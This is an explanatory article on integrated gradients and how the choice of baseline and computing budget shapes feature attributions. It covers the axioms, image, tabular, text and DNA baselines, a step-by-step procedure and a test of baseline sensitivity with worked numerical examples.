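# Baseline choice and computing cost in feature attribution

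## Integrated gradients and why it needs a baseline

Feature attribution techniques explain single outputs of a machine learning model. An attribution is a list of scores that measure how much each input feature (a pixel, a token of text, a column in a table) contributed to one number the model produced, such as the probability of one class. Engineers use attributions to find faults in models, and a doctor might use one to see which part of a scan led to a diagnosis. Integrated gradients is the best known of many attribution methods that measure contribution against a second input, the baseline, which represents the absence of the features.

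*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017), which introduced integrated gradients, applies the method to a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from photographs of the retina. The paper shows the result for one photograph, with an all-black image as the baseline. The scores were concentrated on a few pixels that looked like lesions. Pixels around the edge of a lesion had positive scores and pixels inside it had negative ones, so Sundararajan and colleagues concluded that the network relies on the lesion's boundary.

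A model might use tabular data, such as blood sugar, age and blood pressure, to predict a patient's risk. If it predicts a risk of 0.30 for the patient and 0.10 for a baseline patient, the attribution divides the difference of 0.20 among the columns, perhaps as +0.15 for blood sugar, +0.08 for age and −0.03 for blood pressure. A baseline patient with a different predicted risk would change the amount to be divided.

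### Saturation

Attribution is easy in a linear model, where each feature's value is multiplied by its coefficient. A deep network has no fixed coefficients, but its gradient gives how fast the output changes when each feature changes by a tiny amount. Standard software computes the gradient with one forward and one backward pass. Early attribution methods therefore used the gradient at the input, alone or multiplied by the input.

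The gradient describes the model only near the input, so it can miss a feature's effect on the output. Let $f(x)$ be $x$ clipped to the range 0 to 1, so that $f$ is 0 below that range and 1 above it. At $x = 2$ the function is flat, which is called saturation. The gradient there is 0, so the feature's attribution is 0, and multiplying by the input still gives 0. Yet $x$ is the only feature, and moving it from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1.

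Real networks also saturate. In *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020) ran Inception V4, an image classifier with over 80% accuracy on the ImageNet photo collection, on a series of images that fade in from a baseline to a full photograph. The output for the correct class rose early in the series and then levelled off. The large gradients were all near the baseline end, so a method that measures gradients only at the full photograph misses them. This is the same behaviour as in the clipped function, though a handful of photographs is too few to establish how common it is.

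### The formula

Integrated gradients measures the gradient along the whole way from the baseline to the input. For a model output $F$, an input $x$ and a baseline $x'$, the score of feature $i$ is

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x, x') = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

The expression $x' + \alpha(x - x')$ is a point on the straight line between the baseline and the input. At $\alpha = 0$ it is the baseline, at $\alpha = 1$ it is the input, and at $\alpha = 0.5$ it is an even blend of both. The partial derivative is the slope of the output with respect to feature $i$ at that point. Because $\alpha$ runs over an interval of length 1, the integral is the average slope along the line. The factor in front is the change in feature $i$ from the baseline to the input, so the score is that change times the average slope.

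For the clipped function with input 2 and baseline 0, the line passes through the points $2\alpha$. The slope is 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second, so the average slope is 1/2. Multiplying this by the distance of 2 gives the feature a score of 1, which equals the entire change in the function's output.

A drawback of the distance factor is that a feature whose value equals its baseline value always scores exactly 0, however steep the slope. Sturmfels and colleagues give the example of a patient whose blood sugar reads 0, a fatal level. With an all-zero baseline, blood sugar gets no share of the predicted risk.

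### Completeness and the axioms

The scores of integrated gradients add up to the output at the input minus the output at the baseline. This property is completeness, and it follows in three lines from the fundamental theorem of calculus. Write $g(\alpha) = F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))$ for the output along the line, so that $g(0) = F(x')$ and $g(1) = F(x)$. By the chain rule, $g'(\alpha)$ is the sum over all features of $(x_i - x'_i)$ times the partial derivative at that point. Integrating both sides gives

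$$F(x) - F(x') = \int_0^1 g'(\alpha)\, d\alpha = \sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i(x, x')$$

This derivation holds for any baseline $x'$. Completeness is satisfied by a black image, random noise or another person's medical record, so it can't be used to choose among them. In the clipped example, the feature scores 1 from baseline 0, 0.5 from baseline 0.5, and 0 from baseline 3, and each score satisfies completeness. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of the field, gives an example with two features, where the model is $F = x_1 x_2$ and the input is (1, 1). From the baseline (0, 0), each feature scores 1/2. From the baseline (1, 0), the first scores 0 and the second scores 1. The scores sum to 1 in both cases, but the two attributions disagree about whether the first feature mattered at all. The completeness check is therefore useful for verifying the arithmetic of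 a computed attribution, but it doesn't test the choice of baseline.

Integrated gradients requires the gradient to exist along the line from baseline to input, except at isolated points. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, give the example of $\max(x_1, x_2)$ with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1). The two features are equal along the whole line, so the partial derivatives do not exist there and integrated gradients is undefined. The condition in the 2017 paper is only that the model be differentiable almost everywhere in the input space, which $\max$ satisfies. This is slightly too weak, because a line has no volume in that space, so a model can meet the condition and still have no gradient anywhere on the line.

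Sundararajan and colleagues started from two axioms rather than comparing the formula with rivals empirically, arguing that no empirical test they could think of could separate a bad attribution method from a bad model or an unnatural test image. Under the sensitivity axiom, if an input and a baseline differ in one feature and lead to different outputs, that feature must get a nonzero score. The plain gradient violates this axiom for the clipped function. Implementation invariance requires identical attributions for two networks that return the same output for every input, even if they are built differently.

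Breaking the second axiom is easier than it sounds. With $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ for the larger of $z$ and 0, the 2017 paper compares these two networks:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) - 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big) \quad\text{and}\quad \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big)$$

The two networks agree on every input, and at (3, 1) both return 1. DeepLIFT, an earlier method, divides the change in each unit's output from the baseline by the change in its input, then multiplies these ratios backward through the network. With the baseline (0, 0), its basic rule, Rescale, gives the features 1.5 and −0.5 in the first network but 2 and −1 in the second. Integrated gradients gives 1.5 and −0.5 in both. Sarpong and Commey list DeepLIFT with this rule as implementation-invariant, which the example shows is not true in general. Each pair of scores sums to 1, so checking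 completeness would not reveal the problem.

Integrated gradients satisfies both axioms. It satisfies implementation invariance because it uses only the function's gradients, which are the same for any implementation. It satisfies sensitivity because, if only one feature differs from the baseline, the distance factor gives every other feature a score of 0, and completeness then requires that one feature's score to equal the whole difference in output. The 2017 paper treated sensitivity as a consequence of completeness alone. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022) pointed out in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* that completeness alone does not guarantee sensitivity for attribution methods in general.

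Lundstrom and colleagues also found a larger mistake in the 2017 paper, which claimed that path methods, which add up gradients along some path from baseline to input, are the only ones that satisfy completeness, implementation invariance and two further axioms. The paper took this theorem from the economics of cost sharing, where a larger demand never lowers the total cost and nobody pays a negative share. A network's output can fall as a feature increases, and Lundstrom and colleagues built a counterexample from a path that doubles back. A version of the claim holds with an added axiom, which says that no score may be negative if no feature lowers the output on its way from the baseline to the input. The only methods that satisfy all the axioms are then averages over paths that never double back. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn later gave several sets of axioms and proved that only integrated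 gradients satisfies each set.

The case for the straight line is now fairly solid, but it doesn't justify any particular baseline, because these theorems all take the baseline as given. Apollo Research's *Interpretability* post defends integrated gradients for measuring how the layers inside a network affect one another, but it concedes that the AI safety group had no principled way to pick the baseline. One commenter under the post doubts that completeness is worth wanting at all. The reply was that scores without some such bound would hardly count as attributions, which seems fair, though it is an argument about what the word means.

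### Other methods and their reference values

Most alternatives to integrated gradients also compare the input with a reference, whether or not the user has to choose it. Saliency uses no reference. It is the gradient at the input, usually taken as an absolute value. Input times gradient multiplies the gradient by the feature's value. Sarpong and Commey note that this equals integrated gradients from an all-zero baseline computed at a single point, so its implicit reference is zero. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over many copies of the input with random noise added, and its basic version has no reference. A variant also multiplies by the input, and Sturmfels and colleagues show that it comes close to averaging integrated gradients over baselines made of the input plus noise.

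DeepLIFT requires the user to supply a baseline input. A forward pass on this input produces what *Robust Explainability* (2021), a tutorial on gradient-based methods, calls "reference activations" for the units of the network. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) needs no baseline input. It starts from the output score and passes it back layer by layer, under rules that keep the total constant. In a ReLU network without bias terms, however, one of its common rules reduces to input times gradient, which has an implicit baseline of zero. Grad-CAM works on image networks. It weights each feature map of a late convolutional layer by the average gradient of the class score, adds the maps up, keeps the positive part and enlarges the result to the image's size. It has no reference input, and its scores do not sum to a difference between two outputs.

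The remaining four methods change the input and measure the effect on the output, so they need something to replace the features they remove. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) classifies explanation methods partly by this choice. Occlusion slides a patch across the image and records how far the output drops at each position. Its implicit reference is the colour of the patch, typically grey. The paper lists this reference as zeros, which is equivalent for a network whose input pixels have the average colour subtracted. RISE covers the image with many random masks and scores each pixel by the average output over the masks that leave it visible. It also replaces the hidden pixels with zeros. LIME fits a small linear model to the outputs on altered copies of the input and uses the model's coefficients as scores. Its reference is a default value for images and a distribution of replacement values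 for tabular data.

SHAP estimates the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff. A feature's score is the average change in output when that feature is added, over all the orders in which the features could be added. Features not yet added take their values from a set of background data, which serves as the baseline. SHAP and integrated gradients can disagree even with the same baseline. For the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at the input (1, 3) with baseline (0, 0), integrated gradients gives all the credit to $x_1$, while the Shapley value gives each feature half. Sundararajan and colleagues called a preference for either answer "somewhat subjective".

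A user of most of these methods therefore has to decide what to compare the input against and how much computing to use. Software approximates the integral in the formula with a sum over a finite number of points on the line, called steps, and each step needs a forward and backward pass. The 2017 paper suggests between 20 and 300 steps, whereas saliency needs only one. Sampling methods such as RISE and SHAP also need more passes to give more precise results. A user can make both decisions without noticing. According to Seldon's *IntegratedGradients* page, which documents the method in the company's Alibi library, a user who supplies no baseline gets one with every feature set to 0, and the example code on the page runs 50 steps.

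## Choosing a baseline

In a model that multiplies two features, like the survey's example above, a change of baseline can even reverse their ranking. Let $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$ and let the input be (3, 2), so that the output is 6. The slope with respect to $x_1$ is $x_2$, and the slope with respect to $x_2$ is $x_1$. Each slope changes at a constant rate along a straight line, so its average lies halfway between its values at the two ends. For a baseline $(x_1', x_2')$, integrated gradients therefore gives

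$$\mathrm{IG}_1 = (3 - x_1')\,\frac{2 + x_2'}{2}, \qquad \mathrm{IG}_2 = (2 - x_2')\,\frac{3 + x_1'}{2}$$

The model returns 0 for each of these three baselines:

| Baseline | Score of $x_1$ | Score of $x_2$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| (2, 0) | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| (0, 1) | 4.5 | 1.5 | 6 |

All three attributions satisfy completeness, but $x_2$ gets five times as much credit as $x_1$ with the baseline (2, 0) and only a third as much with (0, 1).

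Both answers are valid. Suppose $x_1$ is the number of units a shop sells and $x_2$ is the price, so the output is revenue. The baseline (2, 0) describes a month in which the shop gave two units away, so most of the later revenue comes from charging for units. If the baseline is instead (0, 1), a month with a price of 1 and no customers, most of the later revenue comes from attracting customers.

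A common rule is to pick a baseline with a neutral output. In *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution*, Goh, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2020) give the usual reason, which is that if the output at the baseline is close to zero, the scores add up to approximately the model's output for the input. All three baselines in the table follow this rule, as do infinitely many others. Moving the baseline from (0, 0) to (3, 0) steadily lowers the score of $x_1$ from 3 to 0, while the output at the baseline stays at 0. The rule therefore doesn't determine a single baseline, and the user also has to decide what it means for a feature to be absent.

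### Constant values

Zero is the usual baseline, often because it is the software's default. For photographs it normally means a black image, which shows no object. Black pixels are then treated as missing and score 0 because they match the baseline. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* includes a photograph of a killer whale whose black parts get no credit for the label. A white baseline causes the same problem for white pixels, and no single colour avoids it. The zero score is partly deliberate, since a missing feature should get no credit. That is reasonable for an unlit background but hard to justify for the whale's black parts, which belong to the object being labelled.

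Goh and colleagues add that a black image is a statistical outlier for most pretrained networks. The comparison then starts from an output that training did little to make accurate.

A zero baseline can be worse in tabular data. For blood sugar, it describes a patient with no sugar in their blood, which is fatal. A patient whose own reading is 0 gets no score for it, but healthy readings are far more common. If the model has learned that very low sugar is dangerous, a healthy reading may get a large negative score because it is compared with a fatal one. The score is calculated correctly, but few doctors would want that comparison.

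The meaning of a zero baseline also depends on preprocessing. Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026) note in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* that zero represents the average state once the user has standardised the inputs by subtracting each feature's mean and dividing by its spread. The same zero baseline can therefore represent an average patient or a grey image when the inputs are standardised, and an impossible patient or a black image when they are not.

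A user can also choose the mean deliberately, so that an absent feature is treated as having its average value. Every feature then stays within its normal range, and a feature at its average scores 0, which is easier to defend than giving black pixels a score of 0. *Guidelines for the Choice of the Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (Morasso, Dolci and colleagues, 2025) cites a benchmark by Arras and colleagues in which a mean image or mean colour gave better attributions than zeros did. However, the average of many inputs may not resemble any of them. Averaging thousands of photographs produces a blurred image, and if patients fall into two distinct groups, the average may lie between the groups, where there are no real patients.

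### Baselines made from the input

A blurred copy of the photograph keeps its broad colours but removes its detail, so absence means the loss of fine structure. People find this intuitive because a badly blurred photograph looks like one with the information taken out. But pixels that resemble their neighbours barely change under blurring, so they get small distance factors and tend to score low. The attribution therefore favours edges and texture, and if a network recognises a bird by a large patch of plain yellow, the patch might get little credit. The user must also choose the width of the blur, and a narrow one may leave the object recognisable.

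The farthest image avoids the distance problem by setting each pixel to whichever end of the allowed range is farther from its original value, so no pixel can match its baseline. Absence then means being as different as possible from the original, which is odd. Sturmfels and colleagues object that the result still contains a lot of information about the original, and for a black and white photograph it looks like a harsh negative with the outlines still visible. The baseline also jumps in the middle of the range. On a scale from 0 to 1, a pixel at 0.49 gets the baseline 1 and a pixel at 0.51 gets the baseline 0. Their distance factors are −0.51 and +0.51, so two neighbouring pixels that look the same may receive scores with opposite signs.

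A baseline can be made by adding Gaussian noise to the input photograph. With very little noise, the baseline almost equals the input, so the model's two outputs are nearly the same and there is hardly any difference to divide among the pixels. With a lot of noise, clipped to the pixel range, the baseline approaches uniform static. The noise level therefore determines whether the attribution describes the model's behaviour close to the input or over a wide range.

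### Noise and training data

A uniform noise baseline represents absence by giving each pixel a random value, so it favours no colour. A few pixels in the input will match their random values by chance, which leaves specks in the attribution. Averaging over many noise images removes the specks, but noise is still an unfamiliar input, so Goh and colleagues judge a noise baseline no more meaningful than a black one.

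The training data offer realistic inputs to draw from instead. Expected gradients, which Erion and colleagues proposed, averages integrated gradients over baselines from a distribution $D$, usually the training set:

$$\mathrm{EG}_i(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim D,\ \alpha \sim U(0,1)}\left[(x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\right]$$

To compute it, software repeatedly draws a training example $x'$ and a position $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, evaluates the expression in brackets, and averages the results. An absent feature is one that could have had any value that occurs in the data. The scores sum to the model's output for the input minus its average output over $D$.

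*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* shows the benefit of expected gradients in an experiment on a version of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. In this version, the brightness of the top left corner indicates the digit: black for 0, white for 9, and shades of grey between. Removing the corner patch from the test images confirmed that the trained network relied heavily on it. Expected gradients highlighted the corner. With a black baseline, integrated gradients would have to give the corner a score of 0 for every image of the digit 0, because the corner is black in those images too. The article also includes the output of a plain edge detector, which traced the digit neatly without using the network. A user judging by eye would probably have chosen this tracing over the expected gradients result.

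Expected gradients has its own blind spot, which is easiest to see in a linear model. If feature $i$ has the coefficient $w_i$, the gradient is $w_i$ everywhere, and the formula reduces to

$$\mathrm{EG}_i(x) = w_i\big(x_i - \mathbb{E}[x'_i]\big)$$

In a linear model, averaging integrated gradients scores over many baselines gives the same score as using the mean of those baselines. A feature at its average value therefore scores 0, even though few of the baselines share that value. In a nonlinear model the two methods can give different scores, but positive scores against low baselines can still cancel negative scores against high ones.

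Drawing baselines from real examples also makes only the ends of the straight-line path realistic. The midpoint between a photograph of a goldfinch and one of a truck is a double exposure of both, and a training set contains few such images. Every straight-line method has this problem, whatever its baseline. Whether users should run models on such inputs at all is still disputed. Realistic baselines at least remove one source of unrealistic inputs, but convergence is slower. For the same number of samples, expected gradients comes less close to completeness than integrated gradients from one baseline.

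### Neutral points and contrasting examples

Morasso and colleagues try to make the rule of neutral output precise. For a classifier with two classes, their optimal baseline lies on the decision boundary, where the model gives each class a probability of 0.5. Absence then means that the evidence for either class is gone. The baseline must also lie among the data and be the closest such point to the input. These two conditions usually single out one neutral point. For the product model, the nearest point to (3, 2) with output 0 is (3, 0), which gives all 6 to $x_2$ and nothing to $x_1$.

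Morasso and colleagues' search for boundary points starts at an input and checks which class the model predicts. It moves towards a randomly chosen example of the other class, taking larger steps when the output is farther from 0.5, and repeats until the output is close enough to 0.5. The user then picks the nearest of the points it finds. They tested the search on four synthetic datasets, the largest made of 2,500 simulated brain images in which 53 of 5,290 features carried information. The points agreed well with the boundaries from two existing mapping tools, except on a spiral-shaped dataset where one of the tools failed.

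This is decent evidence that the search finds the boundary, but the evidence that the nearest boundary point makes the best baseline is much weaker. It consists mainly of examples in which this baseline gave only positive scores, while a distant one gave both positive and negative scores. Morasso and colleagues treat the mixed signs as corruption, caused by a line that crosses several pieces of the boundary.

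The positive scores seem to come from the geometry, as a linear example shows. Take $F = 2x_1 + x_2 - 2$, where $x_1$ is standardised blood sugar, $x_2$ is standardised age and the boundary is at $F = 0$. One patient has very high sugar and average age, (2, 0), and another has average sugar and extreme age, (0, 4). Both have an output of 2. The shortest path to the boundary follows the direction of the coefficients, so the nearest boundary points are (1.2, −0.4) and (−0.8, 3.6). From these baselines, integrated gradients gives both patients the same scores, 1.6 for sugar and 0.4 for age. Each feature's share depends only on the squares of the coefficients, so it can't be negative. From the mean baseline (0, 0), where the output is −2, the first patient's scores are 4 for sugar and 0 for age, and the second's are 0 and 4.

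The nearest boundary point shows which small change would flip the decision, but it is a poor guide to what is unusual about a particular patient. Which point is nearest also depends on the units, such as whether age is measured in months or years.

Another option is to use an example from a contrasting class as the baseline. To explain why a classifier labelled a photograph as a wolf, a user could choose a photograph of a husky, and a feature then counts as absent when it has the husky photograph's value. This fits the way people often ask for explanations, and the baseline is a real input. But the two photographs will also differ in pose, lighting and background, and all of these differences can receive credit. A different husky photograph would give different attributions. Choosing the most similar example, or averaging over many, reduces the problem. The user should also explain the difference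 between the classifier's wolf and husky scores, since the wolf score alone doesn't capture the contrast.

### Text, tables and DNA

Language models turn each token, a word or piece of a word, into a list of numbers called an embedding. Integrated gradients follows a line from the baseline's embeddings to the input's, then adds up the scores within each token. Sundararajan and colleagues used the all-zero embedding as the baseline for text, arguing that unimportant words tend to have small embeddings. However, no actual word has that embedding, so the model has never had to process it.

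A baseline can use the padding token, which fills short texts up to a common length, to represent missing words. However, models are usually set to ignore padding, and its embedding may have had little or no training. If the user turns that setting off to compute the attribution, the model has to process a token it has hardly learned to use. The mask token is a better choice in models like BERT, which learn by filling in blanks, because there it stands for an unknown word. But a text made entirely of mask tokens is still far from anything in BERT's training, which hides only about 15% of the tokens, and most models that generate text have no mask token.

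Sarpong and Commey list a paraphrase as another baseline for text. It suits questions about wording because the meaning stays roughly fixed. Its use is limited because the paraphrase and the original must have the same number of tokens to be lined up position by position. With any baseline, users normally leave the position information and the start and end markers unchanged so that these don't receive part of the credit.

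In tabular data, the mean and the median are quick to compute for numeric columns, but a categorical column has no sensible average. If three types of housing are encoded as three columns of zeros and ones, averaging each column can produce a baseline applicant who is 50% tenant, 30% owner and 20% lodger. Using the most common category avoids the fractions, but a baseline built column by column may still combine incompatible values, such as an age of 19 and thirty years of employment. Drawing baselines from real records in the data avoids such combinations, which is a good reason to do it.

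Models of DNA usually encode each position as four numbers, with a 1 for the letter present and 0 for the other three. A baseline of all zeros represents no letter, and 0.25 in each place represents any letter with equal chance, but neither is a possible sequence. A common alternative is to shuffle the input sequence, usually in a way that keeps the counts of adjacent pairs. Shuffling breaks up the short patterns that proteins bind to but keeps the overall composition, so the attributions reflect the order of the letters. A single shuffle can leave many positions unchanged, which then score 0, or create a binding pattern by accident. Averaging over several shuffles helps with both problems. Composition still gets no credit because it is the same in the input and every baseline, so shuffled baselines will hide a model's response to the proportion of G and C.

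### What a baseline is for

Much of the disagreement over these choices comes from different ideas of what a baseline should do. Some researchers want it to represent missing information. Their argument comes from game theory, which both Shapley values and integrated gradients draw on. A player's contribution to a game is what changes when the player joins, so a feature's contribution should be what the model gains from having it. A baseline that carries information of its own distorts the result. *Maximum Entropy Baseline for Integrated Gradients* (2022) takes this view and proposes a uniform baseline designed to be uninformative.

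Choosing a baseline is difficult because most models have no way to leave out an input. Ancona and colleagues, as cited by Morasso and colleagues, point out that the baseline has to come from the range of possible inputs, so a feature that happens to have the baseline value is indistinguishable from a missing one. An image that looks uninformative to a person may also push a network towards some class.

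Probability theory offers two more careful definitions of a missing feature. Sarpong and Commey distinguish the marginal choice, which replaces an unknown feature with values drawn regardless of the known features, from the conditional choice, which draws only values that fit the known features. The two agree in general only if the features are independent. Suppose a model returns $x_1$ and ignores $x_2$, but in the data $x_2$ is always a copy of $x_1$. Under the marginal choice, $x_2$ gets a Shapley value of 0. Under the conditional choice, learning either feature reveals the output, so each gets half the credit, even though the model never uses $x_2$. Someone auditing the model would want the marginal answer, while someone asking which measurements carry information might prefer the conditional one, so the choice depends on what the user wants to know.

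Another response, when nobody can justify one particular baseline, is to treat the baseline as a nuisance parameter and average over many. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2023) argue in *Rethink Baseline of Integrated Gradients from the Perspective of Shapley Value* that integrated gradients needs several baselines rather than one. Goh and colleagues go further and suggest that there may be no fixed baseline that suits every input and stays close to the data. The argument for averaging is strong when the baselines are noise or shuffled DNA, because nobody cares which random draw the software made.

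Averaging works less well when the baselines stand for different things. The mean of the three attributions in the opening example is about (2.8, 3.2), which looks like a near tie and hides a complete reversal. Counting the baseline (2, 0) twice changes the mean to about (2.4, 3.6), so the user still has to decide how much weight to give each baseline. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* raises the same concern about choosing a distribution. Averaging also doesn't always improve an attribution by much. When Goh and colleagues went from one noise baseline to five, on 1,000 ImageNet photographs and a DenseNet121 classifier, their measure of roughness fell from 1.62 to 1.52, but their measure of how well the scores picked out influential pixels (lower is better) barely changed, from 21.51 to 21.54.

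The remaining view is that users specify their question by choosing a baseline. Any attribution divides up the difference between the model's outputs for the input and the baseline, so it explains why the model produced the first output rather than the second. Higgs and colleagues describe an example from climate science. In 2023, Mamalakis and colleagues trained a network to predict the average global temperature from a map of the year's temperatures, and explained its prediction for 2022 with several baselines. With a map of zeros, the attribution explains why the prediction was 15.4°C instead of 0°C, and the scores covered the tropics and subtropics. With the average map for 1850–1880, it explains why 2022 was warmer than the pre-industrial period, and land and mid-latitude oceans stood out. With a projected map for 2025, it explains why 2022 was 0.3°C cooler, and the scores were small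 everywhere. These attributions differ on which regions matter, but they don't contradict one another because each explains a different temperature difference.

Higgs and colleagues' own experiment also supports this view. They used the Lorenz-63 system, three equations from 1963 that describe simplified convection and behave chaotically. They trained a small network to forecast the three variables a short time ahead, with an $R^2$ of 0.9999. Because the true equations are known, they could put the true gradients into the attribution formulas and obtain a reference answer for each type of method. The three references were the plain gradient, the gradient times the state, and the sum of gradients along the line from the average state.

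Over 500 sampled states, methods with a built-in reference, such as input times gradient, and methods with a chosen baseline, such as integrated gradients, each agreed best with the reference built the same way. The sizes of their scores correlated with the matching reference at 0.86 to 0.99, excluding one LRP rule that behaved differently, but with the other type's reference at only 0.19 to 0.33. The signs of the scores agreed better, at 65–76% even for the wrong reference, so a user who checked only the signs could miss most of the disagreement.

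This doesn't isolate the effect of the baseline, because the two types also use the gradient differently, and the average state was the only baseline that Higgs and colleagues chose explicitly. More importantly, even complete knowledge of the equations didn't remove the need for a baseline, since the reference for integrated gradients also required one. The alternatives are not obviously better physically, because the system never visits the all-zero state and an average state may be impossible too. Accurate forecasts didn't guarantee accurate explanations, which departed most from their references in the stable regions, where the network forecast best.

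The question view also has weaknesses. A clear question can still require a baseline for which the model's output isn't useful. For example, a map showing exactly 0°C everywhere is presumably nothing like the maps in the climate network's training data. The view is also open to misuse, since a user who dislikes an attribution can find a question that gives one they prefer. Finally, most questions describe a group rather than a single input, as with "compared with a healthy patient", which fits thousands of people.

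*A Canonical Background Distribution for Shapley Attribution* (Hentschel, 2026) addresses the last problem for SHAP. Hentschel objects that users choose their background data, whether the full training set, a random subset or a few cluster centres, because it is representative or needs little computation, when they should choose it to suit the question. If the question is why the output differs from the model's unconditional prediction, the paper treats a localised part of the observed data as the natural reference. There is a good argument for using real records whose outputs are close to the average. Scores against the full training set already sum to the output minus the average, but they mix comparisons with very high-risk and very low-risk records. With records near the average, every comparison would start from about the same neutral output, and the data would determine how much each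 kind of neutral record counts, a weighting the opening example lacked. The idea is weaker for a confident classifier whose outputs cluster near 0 and 1, because few records lie near the average and those few may be unusual.

The question view seems the strongest of the three, largely because it can include the other two. A user can ask about missing information, and averaging is right when the question is about a group. The view's weaknesses are reasons to settle on the question early and to check that the model can handle it.

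### A procedure

1. Before computing any attribution, complete the sentence "Why is the output this rather than ...?" For the patient with a predicted risk of 0.30, the ending might be "the average risk in this clinic" or "her own risk last year".

2. If the ending names one real input, use it as the baseline. Last year's record, an earlier climate and the unedited version of a sentence all qualify.

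3. If the ending names a group, draw baselines from that group and use expected gradients. A comparison with healthy patients needs healthy patients only, and the full training set would answer something else. If the ending is the average prediction, records with outputs near the average are worth trying alongside the full set.

4. If the user wants to know what would flip a decision, use the nearest boundary point that lies among the data. Report the change in each feature as well as its score, because the scores alone may be much the same for everybody.

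5. If nobody can complete the sentence, fall back on the training data for images and tables and on several shuffled copies for DNA. For text, use the mask token if the model has one, and otherwise the padding token or zero embedding, with more caution. Say in the write-up that this was a default.

6. Run the model on the baseline. If the sentence says "rather than a low risk" and the baseline's output is 0.6, the baseline is wrong for the question. Then list the features that equal their baseline values, since they score 0 whatever the model does, and look at a few inputs partway along the line.

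7. Repeat the attribution with another baseline that fits the same sentence equally well. If the top features change places, as they did between (2, 0) and (0, 1), the sentence is too vague to support a ranking, and the user should either sharpen it or report both results.

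## Testing whether an explanation depends on the baseline

Repeating an attribution with a second baseline, the last step of the procedure above, is a small test of whether the explanation depends on the baseline. Users can compare the two heat maps by eye, but maps with the same outline may rank the pixels quite differently. Comparing them numerically takes only slightly more work.

### Running the test

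1. Fix the trained model, the input, the output to explain and the number of steps. A classifier's probability for a class and the raw score behind it are different outputs, and switching between them changes the attribution too.

2. Choose three to five baselines that all fit the same question. Adding one that nobody would defend, such as a fatal blood sugar reading, makes almost any explanation look unstable.

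3. Compute one attribution per baseline, and check each for completeness.

4. Compare every pair of attributions on three measures: rank correlation, overlap among the highest-scoring features, and the share of features whose signs agree.

5. Rerun one random baseline with several seeds, and see whether changing the kind of baseline alters the attribution more than changing the seed does.

6. Do this for many inputs. Report how much the agreement varies between inputs as well as its average.

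Kendall's tau is a convenient rank correlation because it only involves counting. It is the number of feature pairs that both attributions put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Identical rankings give 1, reversed rankings give −1, and unrelated rankings give about 0.

As a small case, suppose a shop's monthly income is

$$F = x_1 x_2 + x_1 + x_3 - x_4$$

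Here $x_1$ is the number of units sold, $x_2$ is the price, $x_3$ is the number of gift cards and $x_4$ is the number of refunds. The $x_1$ term that stands alone is a delivery fee of 1 per unit, and each gift card or refund is also worth 1. The month to explain is (3, 2, 4, 1), with an income of 12. One baseline is a month with no business, and the other is a promotional month, (2, 0, 1, 2), in which the shop gave away two units. If software picks the promotional month at random, a different random seed might return (2, 0, 0, 2).

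| Feature | No business | Promotion, seed 1 | Promotion, seed 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Price | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Gift cards | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Refunds | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sum | 12 | 11 | 12 |

Four features make six pairs. With no business and the first promotional month as baselines, the attributions order three pairs the same way and three differently, so tau is 0. Only gift cards are in the top two for both baselines, and refunds change sign. The two promotional months give the same ranking and the same signs, so tau is 1. In this example, the explanation therefore depends far more on the choice between no business and a promotion than on which promotional month is drawn.

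The overlap should be compared with what chance would produce. Two lists of $k$ features drawn at random from $n$ share $k^2/n$ features on average. In the shop example that is one feature out of two, so an overlap of one is no better than chance.

In large inputs, positions with negligible scores can also dominate the rank correlation. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176 positions, and if most of them are background with scores near 0, their order is mostly noise. Adding up the scores within small regions before ranking them helps, as does ignoring the signs of negligible scores.

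Integrated gradients with a fixed baseline, such as a black image, uses no random seed. A rerun returns the same scores apart from rounding, so any larger change must come from the baseline or from too few steps. If there is enough compute, a user can also retrain the model with a new seed and compare the rankings. If retraining changes the order of the top features as much as a new baseline does, the ranking was already unstable with the original baseline.

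### Tests on images and brain recordings

In *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested three baselines on 500 ImageNet photographs with a ResNet18 classifier: a black image, an image of the average value in each colour channel, and a blurred copy of the photograph. They compared plain integrated gradients with Guided Integrated Gradients and their own method, Spectral Integrated Gradients. Both of these methods replace the straight line from the baseline to the photograph with another path.

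The attributions were scored with DiffID, a faithfulness metric that combines two curves. The deletion curve shows the model's confidence as pixels are removed, from the highest-scoring to the lowest. The insertion curve starts with the pixels removed and shows the confidence as they are restored in the same order. A good attribution makes confidence fall early during deletion and rise early during insertion. DiffID is the area under the insertion curve minus the area under the deletion curve, so higher is better.

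| Method | Zero | Mean | Blur | Order (zero / mean / blur) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.1564 | 0.2720 | 0.3036 | 3rd / 3rd / 2nd |
| Guided | 0.2540 | 0.3320 | 0.2884 | 2nd / 1st / 3rd |
| Spectral | 0.3453 | 0.3247 | 0.3138 | 1st / 2nd / 1st |

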